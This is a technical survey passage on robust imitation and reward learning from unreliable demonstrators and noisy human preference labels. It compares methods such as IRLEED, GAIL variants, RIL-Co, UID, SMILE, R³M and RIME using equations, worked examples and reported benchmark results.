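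A score above 1 is a weaker result than it seems, because scores are relative to the best demonstrator, who also did worse in the noisy data sets. That demonstrator earned 277 points in the clean data but only 171 when all demonstrators were imprecise and biased. A score of 1.28 in the latter case therefore corresponds to about 219 points, well below what clean demonstrations make possible. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated the imperfect demonstrators by adding random errors to a trained Q-function and limiting the demonstrators' precision, which closely follows the model that IRLEED assumes. They report no spread for these averages.

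The Atari tests match the model less closely. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined games played by a trained program with games that skilled people played in a web browser. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ, an average gain of 17%. The two methods were almost equal when only the program's games were used.

The people had scored higher than the program on both games, so this result does not show that IRLEED filtered out bad players. The people's recordings had different colours and a different frame rate, which made them harder to learn from. IRLEED estimates how well a source fits the shared model, and a mismatch in the recording can affect that fit as much as a lack of skill.

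"Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" tests its method, IRLEED, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a mixture of data from policies that earned 3,457, 2,121 and 216 points. Over 15 repetitions, IRLEED outperformed IQ on the mixture but did not match the performance achievable with the best policy's data alone. The paper gives no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward function than plain inverse reinforcement learning.

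### Reliability that varies by place or time

IRLEED gives each person the same precision everywhere. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let precision vary from state to state:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s))

A high μ(s) means nearly random choices in state s, so 1/μ(s) acts as α. The algorithm first learns the reward and then adjusts the reward and μ together to maximise the likelihood. It needs no quality labels, because μ depends on features of the state, such as the density of the road network. However, all demonstrators share the same μ, so the method can learn that drivers are less consistent downtown but not that a particular driver is careless.

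Bui and colleagues tested it on 1,832 taxi trips in Borlänge, Sweden. On held-out trips, the average overlap between predicted and actual routes rose from 87.6% with plain maximum-entropy IRL to 89.3%, and the share of trips with at least 90% overlap rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. These gains in prediction are modest, and because the drivers' true rewards are unknown, the test can't show whether the learned rewards are more accurate. A high μ at a junction could reflect carelessness or something the features leave out, such as roadworks.

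People may also become more or less reliable over time, for example as a student learns or a doctor gets tired. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) presents several methods for data from tutoring software and hospitals, where trial and error would be unsafe or impractical. One of them, THEMES, divides each trajectory into segments and lets the reward function change between them. It models a change in behaviour as a change in the demonstrator's goal, so it doesn't estimate reliability.

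Two later methods in the same dissertation do weight demonstrations by quality, but they need outside information. HALIDE uses quality signals to rank whole trajectories, and CCHAL turns such ranks into a weight for each decision. Islam found that adding imperfect trajectories without a ranking made HALIDE's results worse. HALIDE therefore depends on its labels, but this doesn't rule out estimating the same weights from behaviour.

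### Identity as a training signal

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrator identity more directly. Its method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a given state and action. The method assumes that each person's data are a mix of the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, and that people differ only in the share p_i that comes from the optimal policy.

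Suppose two people contribute equal amounts of data, and the share of actions that come from the optimal policy is 0.9 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. If only the optimal policy would take a given action, the probability that it came from the first person is 0.9. If only the suboptimal policy would take it, that probability is 0.1. A guess about who acted therefore also indicates whether the action was good. The algorithm alternates between training the classifier with the current shares and setting each person's share to the fraction of their actions that the classifier labels optimal.

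One can't tell from the data alone which of the two sources is the good one, as with the annotators in Cao and colleagues' work. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five state-action pairs, and they find that one pair is usually enough. This takes very little work, but the expert's check is an external quality label. They also use the true average for another parameter, the fraction of all data to treat as optimal in the second stage of training. A user would have to guess this value.

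The method needs demonstrators whose shares differ widely. With six demonstrators whose true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the error in the estimated shares stayed below 0.004. When the shares ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the error was around 0.1 on most tasks, about as large as the shares. On a simulated four-legged robot, only 52% of the actions that the classifier labelled optimal were optimal. Further training, in which the learner practised the task and the algorithm relabelled the data, raised this to 98%.

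In the test where demonstrators' skill varied widely, LEOS-IL's final policies scored at least twice as high as those of any competing method that ignores noise or uses no labels. On the four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 points and ILEED 1,428. But the comparison favours LEOS-IL, which could practise in the simulator while ILEED learned only from recordings. All the bad actions also came from one partly trained policy, as LEOS-IL assumes, whereas ILEED assumes that mistakes are random. Pan and colleagues did not include IRLEED in the comparison.

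## Sorting unlabelled demonstrations while training a classifier as the reward

Many data sets don't record who produced each demonstration, and even when they do, the same person can be more careful on some days than others. The methods in this section start with unsorted demonstrations and select during training which ones to follow. Most build on adversarial imitation, in which a classifier supplies the reward.

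### How a classifier becomes a reward

Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. The learner is a program that controls something, such as a simulated robot, and can practise as often as necessary. A classifier, called the discriminator, is trained on state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from the learner's own attempts. Its output D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrations. The learner's reward is

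r(s,a) = −ln(1 − D(s,a))

so behaviour that could pass for a demonstration earns more. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on this reward, the classifier trains again on the new attempts, and the two steps repeat.

Let p be how often a state-action pair occurs in the demonstrations and q how often it occurs in the learner's behaviour. The optimal classifier gives D = p/(p + q), which makes the reward ln(1 + p/q). The reward is therefore highest for pairs that the learner produces less often than the demonstrators did. Training settles when p = q everywhere. D is then ½ for every pair and the reward is 0.69 whatever the learner does, so what the demonstrators wanted, such as road costs, can't be recovered from the final classifier. GAIL and related methods are mainly useful for apprenticeship learning, where only the policy matters.

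This reward does not depend on whether a demonstration was good. In the earlier example, ten people chose A 86 times and B 14 times, and one person made ten of the B choices. The table shows the reward that the best classifier would give a learner for each option.

| Learner's share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 86% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.64 | 1.34 |

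At first the reward pushes the learner towards A, as it should. But once the learner is better than the average demonstrator, it gets twice as much reward for B as for A, which pulls it back to choosing A 86% of the time. GAIL therefore ends up matching the average demonstrator, as maximum-entropy IRL does.

### A loss function that tolerates contamination

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021) proposed RIL-Co, a method that changes how the classifier learns. Unlike VILD, an earlier method whose development Tangkaratt also led, RIL-Co doesn't require knowing who produced each demonstration.

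Suppose the classifier gives each state-action pair x a score g(x), which is positive if x looks like expert behaviour. The loss function ℓ sets the penalty, ℓ(g) if the label is positive and ℓ(−g) if it is negative. A loss is symmetric if the two penalties always add up to the same constant k:

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = k for every z

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is symmetric, with k = 1. The logistic loss that GAIL normally uses, ln(1 + exp(−z)), is not symmetric, because its penalties at z and −z add up to 1.39 when z = 0 but 5.01 when z = 5.

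To see why symmetry helps, let ε be the contamination rate. The positive examples are the demonstrations, so a share 1 − ε of them is expert behaviour. Among the negative examples, let u be the share that is really expert behaviour, which can happen because the learner improves. With E for an average over expert behaviour and N for an average over non-expert behaviour, the classifier's total loss is

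L = (1 − ε)·E[ℓ(g)] + ε·N[ℓ(g)] + u·E[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − u)·N[ℓ(−g)]

The two middle terms come from wrong labels. Symmetry allows us to replace ℓ(g) with k − ℓ(−g) in the first of them and ℓ(−g) with k − ℓ(g) in the other. Collecting terms gives

L = (1 − ε − u) · {E[ℓ(g)] + N[ℓ(−g)]} + (ε + u)·k

The expression in braces is the loss the classifier would have if every label were correct. As long as 1 − ε − u is positive, the classifier that minimises the contaminated loss also minimises the clean one, and finding it doesn't require knowing ε. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible classifier, the logistic loss would also rank expert behaviour higher under this condition. But with a symmetric loss the equation holds for every g, so even the best classifier of a restricted type is the same with and without contamination. Under the logistic loss, a few mislabelled examples with very large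 penalties can change which restricted classifier is best.

But a symmetric loss alone is not enough. If the learner's attempts are the only negative examples, u is the share of expert behaviour in those attempts, and it rises as the learner improves. Once u exceeds 1 − ε, the factor in front of the braces turns negative and the classifier starts to score bad behaviour above expert behaviour. With 10% contamination, the learner therefore gets stuck at 90% expert behaviour, again matching the mixture in the demonstrations.

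RIL-Co avoids this by adding bad demonstrations to the negative examples. If these make up half of the negatives, u can't exceed ½ even when the learner is perfect, and the factor stays positive for any contamination rate below ½. This is why RIL-Co's main requirement is that experts supply more than half of the demonstrations. The learner, which is trained to maximize the loss, then does best by behaving entirely like the experts.

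The difference in loss between a good and a bad classifier gets small near the limit. At 40% contamination and with a perfect learner, the factor is only 0.1, so the difference is a tenth of what it would be with clean data, and random variation in a small data set could hide it. The argument also assumes that the learner's behaviour is a blend of what the expert and non-expert demonstrators did, but an untrained robot does many things that neither group did.

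### Two classifiers that label data for each other

Because the demonstrations are unlabelled, RIL-Co has to estimate which ones to use as negatives. The simplest way is pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier trains on its own predictions as labels. This can make it more confident in its early mistakes. If it scores an unusual but skilful manoeuvre as bad, the manoeuvre becomes a negative example, and the next round of training lowers its score further.

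Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore combine pseudo-labelling with co-training. They split the demonstrations into two parts and train one classifier on each. Demonstrations that one classifier scores as non-expert become negative examples for the other. Because the classifiers are trained on different data, an accidental mistake by one is less likely to be reinforced, but this does not prevent mistakes that both parts of the data encourage.

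Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on simulated continuous-control tasks with contamination rates from 0 to 40%, all within the range the theory covers. They show the returns as graphs and report that RIL-Co was more robust than the existing methods they compared it with, including ordinary adversarial imitation.

In *Good Better Best*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) later compared RIL-Co with their own method. RIL-Co reached expert performance on a simulated humanoid, where experts supplied most of the data, but its results varied widely during training. Yuan and colleagues suspect that misleading labels from the partner classifier destabilised the reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, experts did not supply most of the data, and RIL-Co failed to learn the expert policy.

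### Weights from the classifier and the policy

Instead of sorting the demonstrations into two groups, one can give each state-action pair a weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, start from the question of what the ideal weights would be. Their answer uses the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average value the demonstrators achieve from the same state. They look for a policy that improves on the demonstrators' expected advantage without moving too far from what they did, with a setting β for how much distance counts. The solution gives each pair the weight

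w(s,a) = exp(advantage/β)

Better actions count exponentially more, as in the softmax choice model.

The reward function is unknown, so the advantage is too. Wang and colleagues replace the advantage with the logarithm of how often the demonstrators choose the action. This takes the place of quality labels by assuming, in effect, that common actions are good. The weight becomes the action's frequency raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, if the demonstrators choose one of two options 86% of the time, that option gets a weight of 0.86 and the other gets 0.14, so the first option's share of the weighted data rises to 97%.

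The frequencies themselves are hard to measure when states and actions are continuous. But the classifier compares the weighted demonstrations with the learner's behaviour, and the learner's action probabilities π(a|s) are known, so the algorithm can work backwards to the weight:

w(s,a) = [π(a|s) · D(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))]^(1/(β+1))

The method, WGAIL, starts with equal weights, then alternates between updating them and training the learner. It stops updating the weights early because the formula for them relies on a classifier that can still tell the two sources apart.

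This can work even when experts are a minority, as long as the mistakes differ. Suppose experts supply 30% of the actions in some state and always do the same thing, while the other 70% are spread evenly over ten different mistakes. With β = 1, the expert action makes up 65% of the weighted data. If all the bad demonstrators make the same mistake, the expert action's share falls to 16%.

The main tests used four simulated robots whose task was to move as far as possible. Half of the demonstrations came from the best policy available and half from an early stage of its training. The table shows how far the learned policies moved the robots.

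| Robot | GAIL | WGAIL | Best demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 113.6 | 182.0 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 85.3 | 190.2 | 195.8 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

When the better half of the demonstrations came from a middling policy instead, three of the four robots still travelled further with WGAIL than with GAIL, but Walker2d travelled less far. Distance is also an unusual measure, since most papers in this area report total reward.

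The estimated weights reflected demonstration quality. With equal amounts of data from an early, a middle and a final policy, the average weights on Ant were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587. Part of this comes from including the learner's own probabilities in the formula. With the better data, the Ant robot reached 155.9 using a simpler weight based only on the classifier and 182.0 using the full formula.

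Wang and colleagues also compared WGAIL with 2IWIL, one of two methods introduced in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu et al., 2019). 2IWIL needs confidence scores for some of the demonstrations. Even with these scores, it outperformed WGAIL in only two of eight comparisons. However, the scores were crude, since every demonstration from the same policy had the same score.

The gains mostly disappeared on the five Atari games. WGAIL scored slightly higher than GAIL on most of them, but neither did well overall. On Pong, for example, WGAIL scored −6.0 and GAIL −6.7, while the expert scored 21.

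The paper mentions robust Bayesian IRL as an earlier way to weight trajectories but doesn't test it. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) presents a companion method that restricts the weight to 0 or 1 and uses the reward from GAIL's classifier to choose which demonstrations to keep.

### Using the learner as an example of bad behaviour

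Weights that depend on the classifier and the policy can become useless if training goes badly, so *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) avoids estimating a weight for each demonstration. Its method, UID, is based on positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on one labelled class and a mixture of unlabelled examples. The learner's own attempts are the labelled class, and the demonstrations are the unlabelled mixture.

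UID assumes that a share m of the demonstrations looks like the learner's current behaviour. The user chooses m. The classifier counts all demonstrations as positive, then subtracts m times the learner's behaviour from them, so only what the learner doesn't yet do remains as a target. With p and q as before, the best classifier is

D = 1 − m·q/p

with 0 as the minimum. (The theorem in the paper prints this with m and 1 − m exchanged, but the training objective leads to the form given here.)

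In the example with A and B, if m = 0.7 and the learner still chooses at random, the reward is 0.90 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B. Under GAIL, the rewards would be 1.00 and 0.25. The bad demonstrations lose their influence because they resemble what a beginner does. The method relies on this resemblance instead of labels. The assumption is plausible for clumsy demonstrators, but much less so for a skilful taxi driver who takes long routes on purpose.

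The protection doesn't last. If the learner reaches 95% A, UID gives a reward of 0.26 for A and 1.39 for B, an even stronger incentive to return to the mixture than in GAIL. Wang and colleagues prove that training can only converge to a learner that matches all the demonstrations, good and bad. They present this as gradual learning, in which the learner imitates the best demonstrations first and the others later. But it also means that UID has no advantage over GAIL once training has converged, so any gain depends on stopping before then.

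In practice UID also did better at the end of training. Wang and colleagues combined it with GAIL and with a variant of GAIL, on three robots. About a quarter of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from three worse ones, which were either earlier versions of that policy from its training or copies with noise added to their actions. UID raised the average return in all 12 comparisons, by between 8% and 52%. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, from 2,159 to 3,276. Against GAIL, four of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the p-values for the other two were 0.07 and 0.16.

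The classifier also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. GAIL's classifier labelled both good and bad demonstrations as positive, while UID's distinguished many of the good ones from the bad. UID's classifier became less accurate on the good demonstrations as training went on, presumably because the learner's behaviour had started to resemble them.

Setting m to 0.7 worked best in most tests, and other values often worked tolerably well. But choosing m by comparing returns requires the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations doesn't have.

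### Cleaning the data for direct imitation

GAIL and the methods built on it require the learner to act in its environment during training, which can be slow or dangerous on a real machine. Behavioural cloning avoids this by training a policy to predict the recorded actions, without a reward function. Three methods are designed to make behavioural cloning robust to bad demonstrations without needing a subset known to be clean. Each makes a different assumption about what bad data look like.

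Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, train an ordinary policy first and then train it again, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the previous policy gave it:

maximise the average of π_old(a|s) · ln π(a|s)

Repeating this concentrates the policy on the most common behaviour. If A makes up 86% of the choices in the data, the policy chooses A 86% of the time at first, 97.4% after one repetition and 99.6% after two. The weight is the same as WGAIL's ideal weight with β = 1, so both methods depend on the assumption that common actions are good. Sasaki and Yamashina derive the weight from a model in which the expert departs from the optimal policy with a small probability at each step. Their algorithm splits the data into several parts, trains a policy on each and averages the policies to make the result more stable.

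The method removes randomness whether or not it was a mistake, so a reward function fitted to the cleaned behaviour would exaggerate the gap between A and B, as it would with strict filtering.

SMILE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, drops a demonstration once the learner is at least as good as the person who produced it. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data one step at a time. SMILE adds increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to recorded actions and trains the model to predict the added noise. The noise stands in for lack of skill, so the number of steps needed to turn one policy's actions into another's measures the gap in skill between them.

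For each demonstration, the algorithm takes the learner's actions in the same states, removes 0, 1, 2 or more steps of noise from them, and checks which number of steps brings them closest to the recorded actions. If that number is 0, removing noise only moves the learner's actions away from the demonstration, so the demonstrator is probably no better than the learner. Yuan and colleagues also drop demonstrations for which the number is 1, to speed up the filtering.

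They checked these estimates on HalfCheetah, where the true returns are known. The next table shows the averages at a point when the learner's own return was about 2,460.

| Return of the demonstration | Estimated steps above the learner |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.00 |
| up to 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 2.16 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 3.13 |
| above 4,000 | 3.00 |

The estimates separate worse demonstrations from better ones quite well, although they don't distinguish between good and very good ones. On most tasks the final policies performed nearly as well as the expert, and a version without the filter did much worse.

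The main data set suits SMILE because Yuan and colleagues made the bad demonstrations by adding Gaussian noise to an expert's actions, which is how the method assumes they arise. This noise has no preferred direction, so removing it recovers the expert's actions. If most demonstrators steered too far left, removing the noise would leave that error in place. In a second test, they used earlier stages of the expert's training as bad demonstrators, and SMILE still learned the expert policy, which is better evidence that it can handle other kinds of mistakes. SMILE only works with continuous actions, such as forces or steering angles. With a short list of possible actions, random changes can turn a bad action into a good one, so more noise no longer means less skill.

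Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, repair bad data instead of discarding them. Their method, DMDR, first looks for outliers among the recorded states and actions separately. It compresses the data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a short summary, then compares how crowded the data are around each summary and around its neighbours. This local comparison is meant to avoid treating rare but essential actions, such as a robot arm closing its grip, as outliers.

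DMDR then labels the less unusual half as clean and the other half as noisy. It trains two diffusion models on the half labelled clean, one to restore actions from states and the other to restore states from actions. Finally, it trains a policy on both the clean and the restored data.

The split into halves doesn't depend on how much noise there is. Chen and colleagues assume that at least half of the data are clean, but if 90% are, at least 44% of the clean actions still go through an unnecessary repair. This does little harm when the repair is accurate, but the repair may replace an unusual clean action with a more typical one.

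Chen and colleagues also assume that each state or action has a small, independent chance of corruption, as with a faulty sensor or an imprecise motor. An incompetent demonstrator is a different problem, because a bad driver's mistakes are related to each other, and a consistently bad trip may contain no single action that stands out. They report better results than existing methods on robot arms, robotic hands and walking robots, under several types of noise.

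### Comparisons between the methods

Each of these papers reports that its own method did best, and their tests overlap only partly. The UID paper has the most useful comparison, which varied the share of optimal demonstrations for the Ant robot from 50% down to about 17%. WGAIL was the best method at 50% but no better than GAIL below 25%. Sasaki and Yamashina's method clearly beat ordinary behavioural cloning at 50% but did worse than it below 25%. UID still did better than GAIL as the share of optimal demonstrations fell.

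This ordering doesn't quite agree with WGAIL's own experiment on the same robot. There, WGAIL still clearly outperformed GAIL when 25% of the demonstrations were optimal, and both methods broke down at 12.5%. The two papers used different mixtures of bad demonstrations and different measures of success, so both results could be right.

Yuan and colleagues compared SMILE with RIL-Co when experts supplied only 14% or 5% of the data. Both methods performed worse and less stably, but SMILE was affected less. RIL-Co is designed for data that comes mostly from experts. SMILE's assumption about noise doesn't require an expert majority, but with so few good recordings, it has little left to imitate after filtering.

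Nearly all of these tests use simulated robots and bad demonstrations generated by a program. One exception is a task in the UID paper, in which a robot arm has to fit a nut onto a peg. The data were ten recordings of human operators, only three of which counted as optimal. UID did better than the four other methods, but one task with ten recordings can't show how well it would do on human data in general.

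Sagheb and Losey (2025) move away from sorting in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. They argue that copying even the best parts of a person's behaviour is limited, because people make noisy inputs and overshoot their goals throughout a demonstration. Their robot also considers actions close to the recorded ones, which the person may have meant to take. This could help when every demonstration is slightly wrong and there is no good group to pick out.

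## Detecting wrong labels in human comparisons

Reward learning from comparisons uses human judgements instead of demonstrations. An annotator sees two short stretches of behaviour, or two answers from a language model to the same prompt, and labels the one they prefer. Most people can judge which of two attempts at a backflip by a simulated robot was better, though few could steer the robot through one. Christiano and colleagues set out a general framework for learning from comparisons in 2017, and developers now commonly use it to train language models.

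Detecting wrong labels in human comparisons has the same form as detecting unreliable demonstrations, except that the possibly unreliable data are judgements about behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods assume that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference in their total rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

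This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax choice model with two options and α = 1. Let the margin m be the reward of the item the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other one. The label then has probability σ(m), and training minimises the sum of −ln σ(m) over all labels. Each label pushes its margin up with strength 1 − σ(m), so, as with demonstrations, a label that contradicts a clear difference in reward has a much larger effect than one that agrees with it.

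A label can contradict the true reward without being an anomaly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels implied by the true rewards. Training still followed nearly the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels. Under this model, contrary labels are common between items of similar value, so a detector has to look for labels that are wrong more often, or in clearer cases, than the model predicts.

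### One offset per comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that a small share of labels is badly wrong. Their method, R³M, adds an offset δ to the margin of each comparison, so that the label has probability σ(m + δ). A positive offset means that something other than the reward made this label more likely. With free offsets the method could explain any label, so it charges for them:

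−ln σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. This L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior on δ. Zheng and colleagues put the same kind of prior on γ, but R³M uses the most probable offset rather than an average.

The best offset for a given reward function has a simple formula. A negative offset never helps, because it makes the label less probable and adds to the penalty. Raising a positive offset slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The two balance when σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ. Taking log-odds gives m + δ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), so

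δ = max(0, ln((1 − λ)/λ) − m)

The algorithm alternates between this formula and a small update of the reward model, which adds almost nothing to the computation.

A wrong label's influence on the reward is 1 − σ(m + δ), which equals λ whenever the offset δ is positive. With λ = 0.1, the offset cuts the influence of a label with a margin of −3 from 0.95 to 0.1, but the influence is still 0.1 at a margin of −30. A reliability weight has no such minimum, because it multiplies the influence by α. The ten Bs in a row from the earlier example had an average α of 0.02, so each has an influence of about 0.01.

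A positive offset doesn't prove that a label is wrong. With λ = 0.1, every label with a margin below 2.2 gets one, including many that agree with the reward function. R³M also fits each comparison's offset separately, so it has the same weakness as fitting one α per action. Treating the choices of the ten people in the earlier example as 100 comparisons between A and B gives an estimated gap of ln(86/(14λ) − 1) for the values of λ below.

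| λ | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 |

The gap was 1.8 with everyone trusted equally and 3.1 without the tenth person. R³M's estimate can be above or below 3.1, because it discounts the tenth person's Bs and everyone else's mistakes by the same amount, and the data don't show which λ is right.

The cap does have an advantage over weights that can fall to zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the whole objective is convex, so it has no local optimum worse than the best one, and R³M can't get trapped by a bad starting reward as EM can.

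Bukharin and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated reward. It has one term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the number of comparisons, and another proportional to the number of rewards divided by n. The bound matches the one for clean data if s is no larger than the number of rewards. But if 10% of the labels are corrupted, s/n stays at 0.1 no matter how many comparisons are collected, so the bound never shrinks to zero.

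The theorem doesn't establish an advantage for R³M either, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over the n comparisons but doesn't average the penalty. Multiplying the objective by n gives a penalty of 1 per unit of offset. A unit of offset always raises the log-likelihood by less than 1, so every offset is zero and the theorem's estimator is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

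### Robots and language models with R³M

For the robotics tests, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from the true rewards of three simulated robots and corrupted them in three ways. The first made labels more random for pairs of similar value. The second gave most weight to the end of each stretch of behaviour. The third and harshest flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The table shows results for the third, as a share of the return a robot earns when trained on the true reward, with ordinary Bradley–Terry training before each arrow and R³M after it.

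| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

Across all three kinds of noise, R³M did better than the baseline in 26 of 27 comparisons, but the differences are often small compared with the spread over ten runs, and at 25% both methods nearly fail. R³M also had more chances to do well, because Bukharin and colleagues chose each method's settings by the return of the resulting policy, and for R³M they tried nine values of λ on top of the settings they tried for the baseline. The chosen values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 with no obvious pattern, and someone with only human labels couldn't choose them by return.

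For language models, they combined R³M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is the increase in its log probability under the model since training began. They trained Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on existing human labels and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the resulting answers with those the model gave before this training.

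| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO, then retraining without suspect labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R³M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

With 800 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so gains of four points over DPO are encouraging but not conclusive. It is also unclear how much the offsets contributed, because Bukharin and colleagues only tried values of λ between 0.65 and 0.85 here, which left even the worst label with at least 65% of its maximum influence on training.

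They found positive offsets for 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. At such values of λ, only labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions get an offset, so these shares aren't error rates.

### RIME: dropping some labels and reversing others

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes suspect labels. It trains robots that keep practising while annotators compare the robots' latest attempts. It measures the mismatch between a label and the reward model's prediction as −ln σ(m), and uses two thresholds to sort the labels.

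The lower threshold is based on the smallest loss a wrong label can have. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ) and each wrong label at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so the loss on a wrong label is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. It then adds a tolerance to the threshold, which shrinks over time, to allow for new behaviour that the reward model hasn't seen as the robot learns. The argument is weakest for close calls, where even a correct label has a loss of about 0.69.

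RIME trains on labels below this threshold. It also reverses and trains on labels above an upper threshold of 6.9, to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. It does not train on labels between the two thresholds. Reversing labels is more reasonable for comparisons than for demonstrations, because if one of two options is wrong, the other must be right.

A poor reward model would reject good labels, so the starting point matters here, as it did for EM. Before any labels arrive, the robot explores and is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RIME warm-starts the reward model by training it to predict this exploration reward, so the reward model, policy and Q-values are consistent when labelling begins.

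In the main tests, a program labelled the comparisons by the true reward and flipped each label with a fixed probability. The table below gives return for the first two tasks and the success rate as a percentage for the other two. RIME builds on PEBBLE, which treats all labels as equally reliable. In the last two columns, both methods had four times as many labels for Hammer and twice as many for the other tasks.

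| Task | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong, more labels | PEBBLE, 30% wrong, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Button press | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 | 22.0 |
| Hammer | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 8.6 |

RIME performs well when 20% of the labels are wrong but badly when 30% are, unless it gets more labels. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest loss, up to 30% of the total, came close to RIME on Quadruped (295) and Button press (74.1), though its limit happened to equal the true error rate.

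The warm start and the filter depend on each other. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the full RIME method scored 741. Its score fell to 457 without the warm start and 492 without the lower threshold, hardly more than PEBBLE's, but only to 693 without label reversal.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from only 100 labels, and it clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Since RIME struggled in simulation when 30% of labels were flipped at random, the students' errors were probably milder, such as misjudging attempts of similar quality. Some may not have been errors at all, because a student and an expert can disagree about what makes a good backflip.

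### Later methods for language models

Work since 2024 suggests that ordinary reward models tolerate random errors better than one might expect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B without trying to detect wrong labels. On the RewardBench test, the model picked the better answer 84.3% of the time when trained with the original labels and 75.7% when half of the labels were random. This makes sense because random flips shrink the margin between two answers without changing which one most labels favor. If annotators prefer A 95% of the time and a quarter of all labels are flipped, A still wins 72.5% of the comparisons.

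Random flips are also the usual way to test robust methods, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. A method that does well in such a test may work less well on errors that all point in the same direction.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) argues that capping a label's pull, a common idea in 2024, isn't enough, and that a flipped label's influence should fall to zero as the label becomes more implausible. It proves that DPO and four of its variants lack this property. R³M isn't among the methods it examines, but R³M also lacks the property because its pull never drops below λ. The paper's own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's pull by the probability the model gives that label, raised to a power k, which yields σ(m)ᵏ · (1 − σ(m)). The table compares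 the pulls, leaving out a constant factor and a term that doesn't depend on the individual label.

| Margin | Bradley–Terry | R³M, λ = 0.75 | R³M, λ = 0.1 | Hölder-DPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
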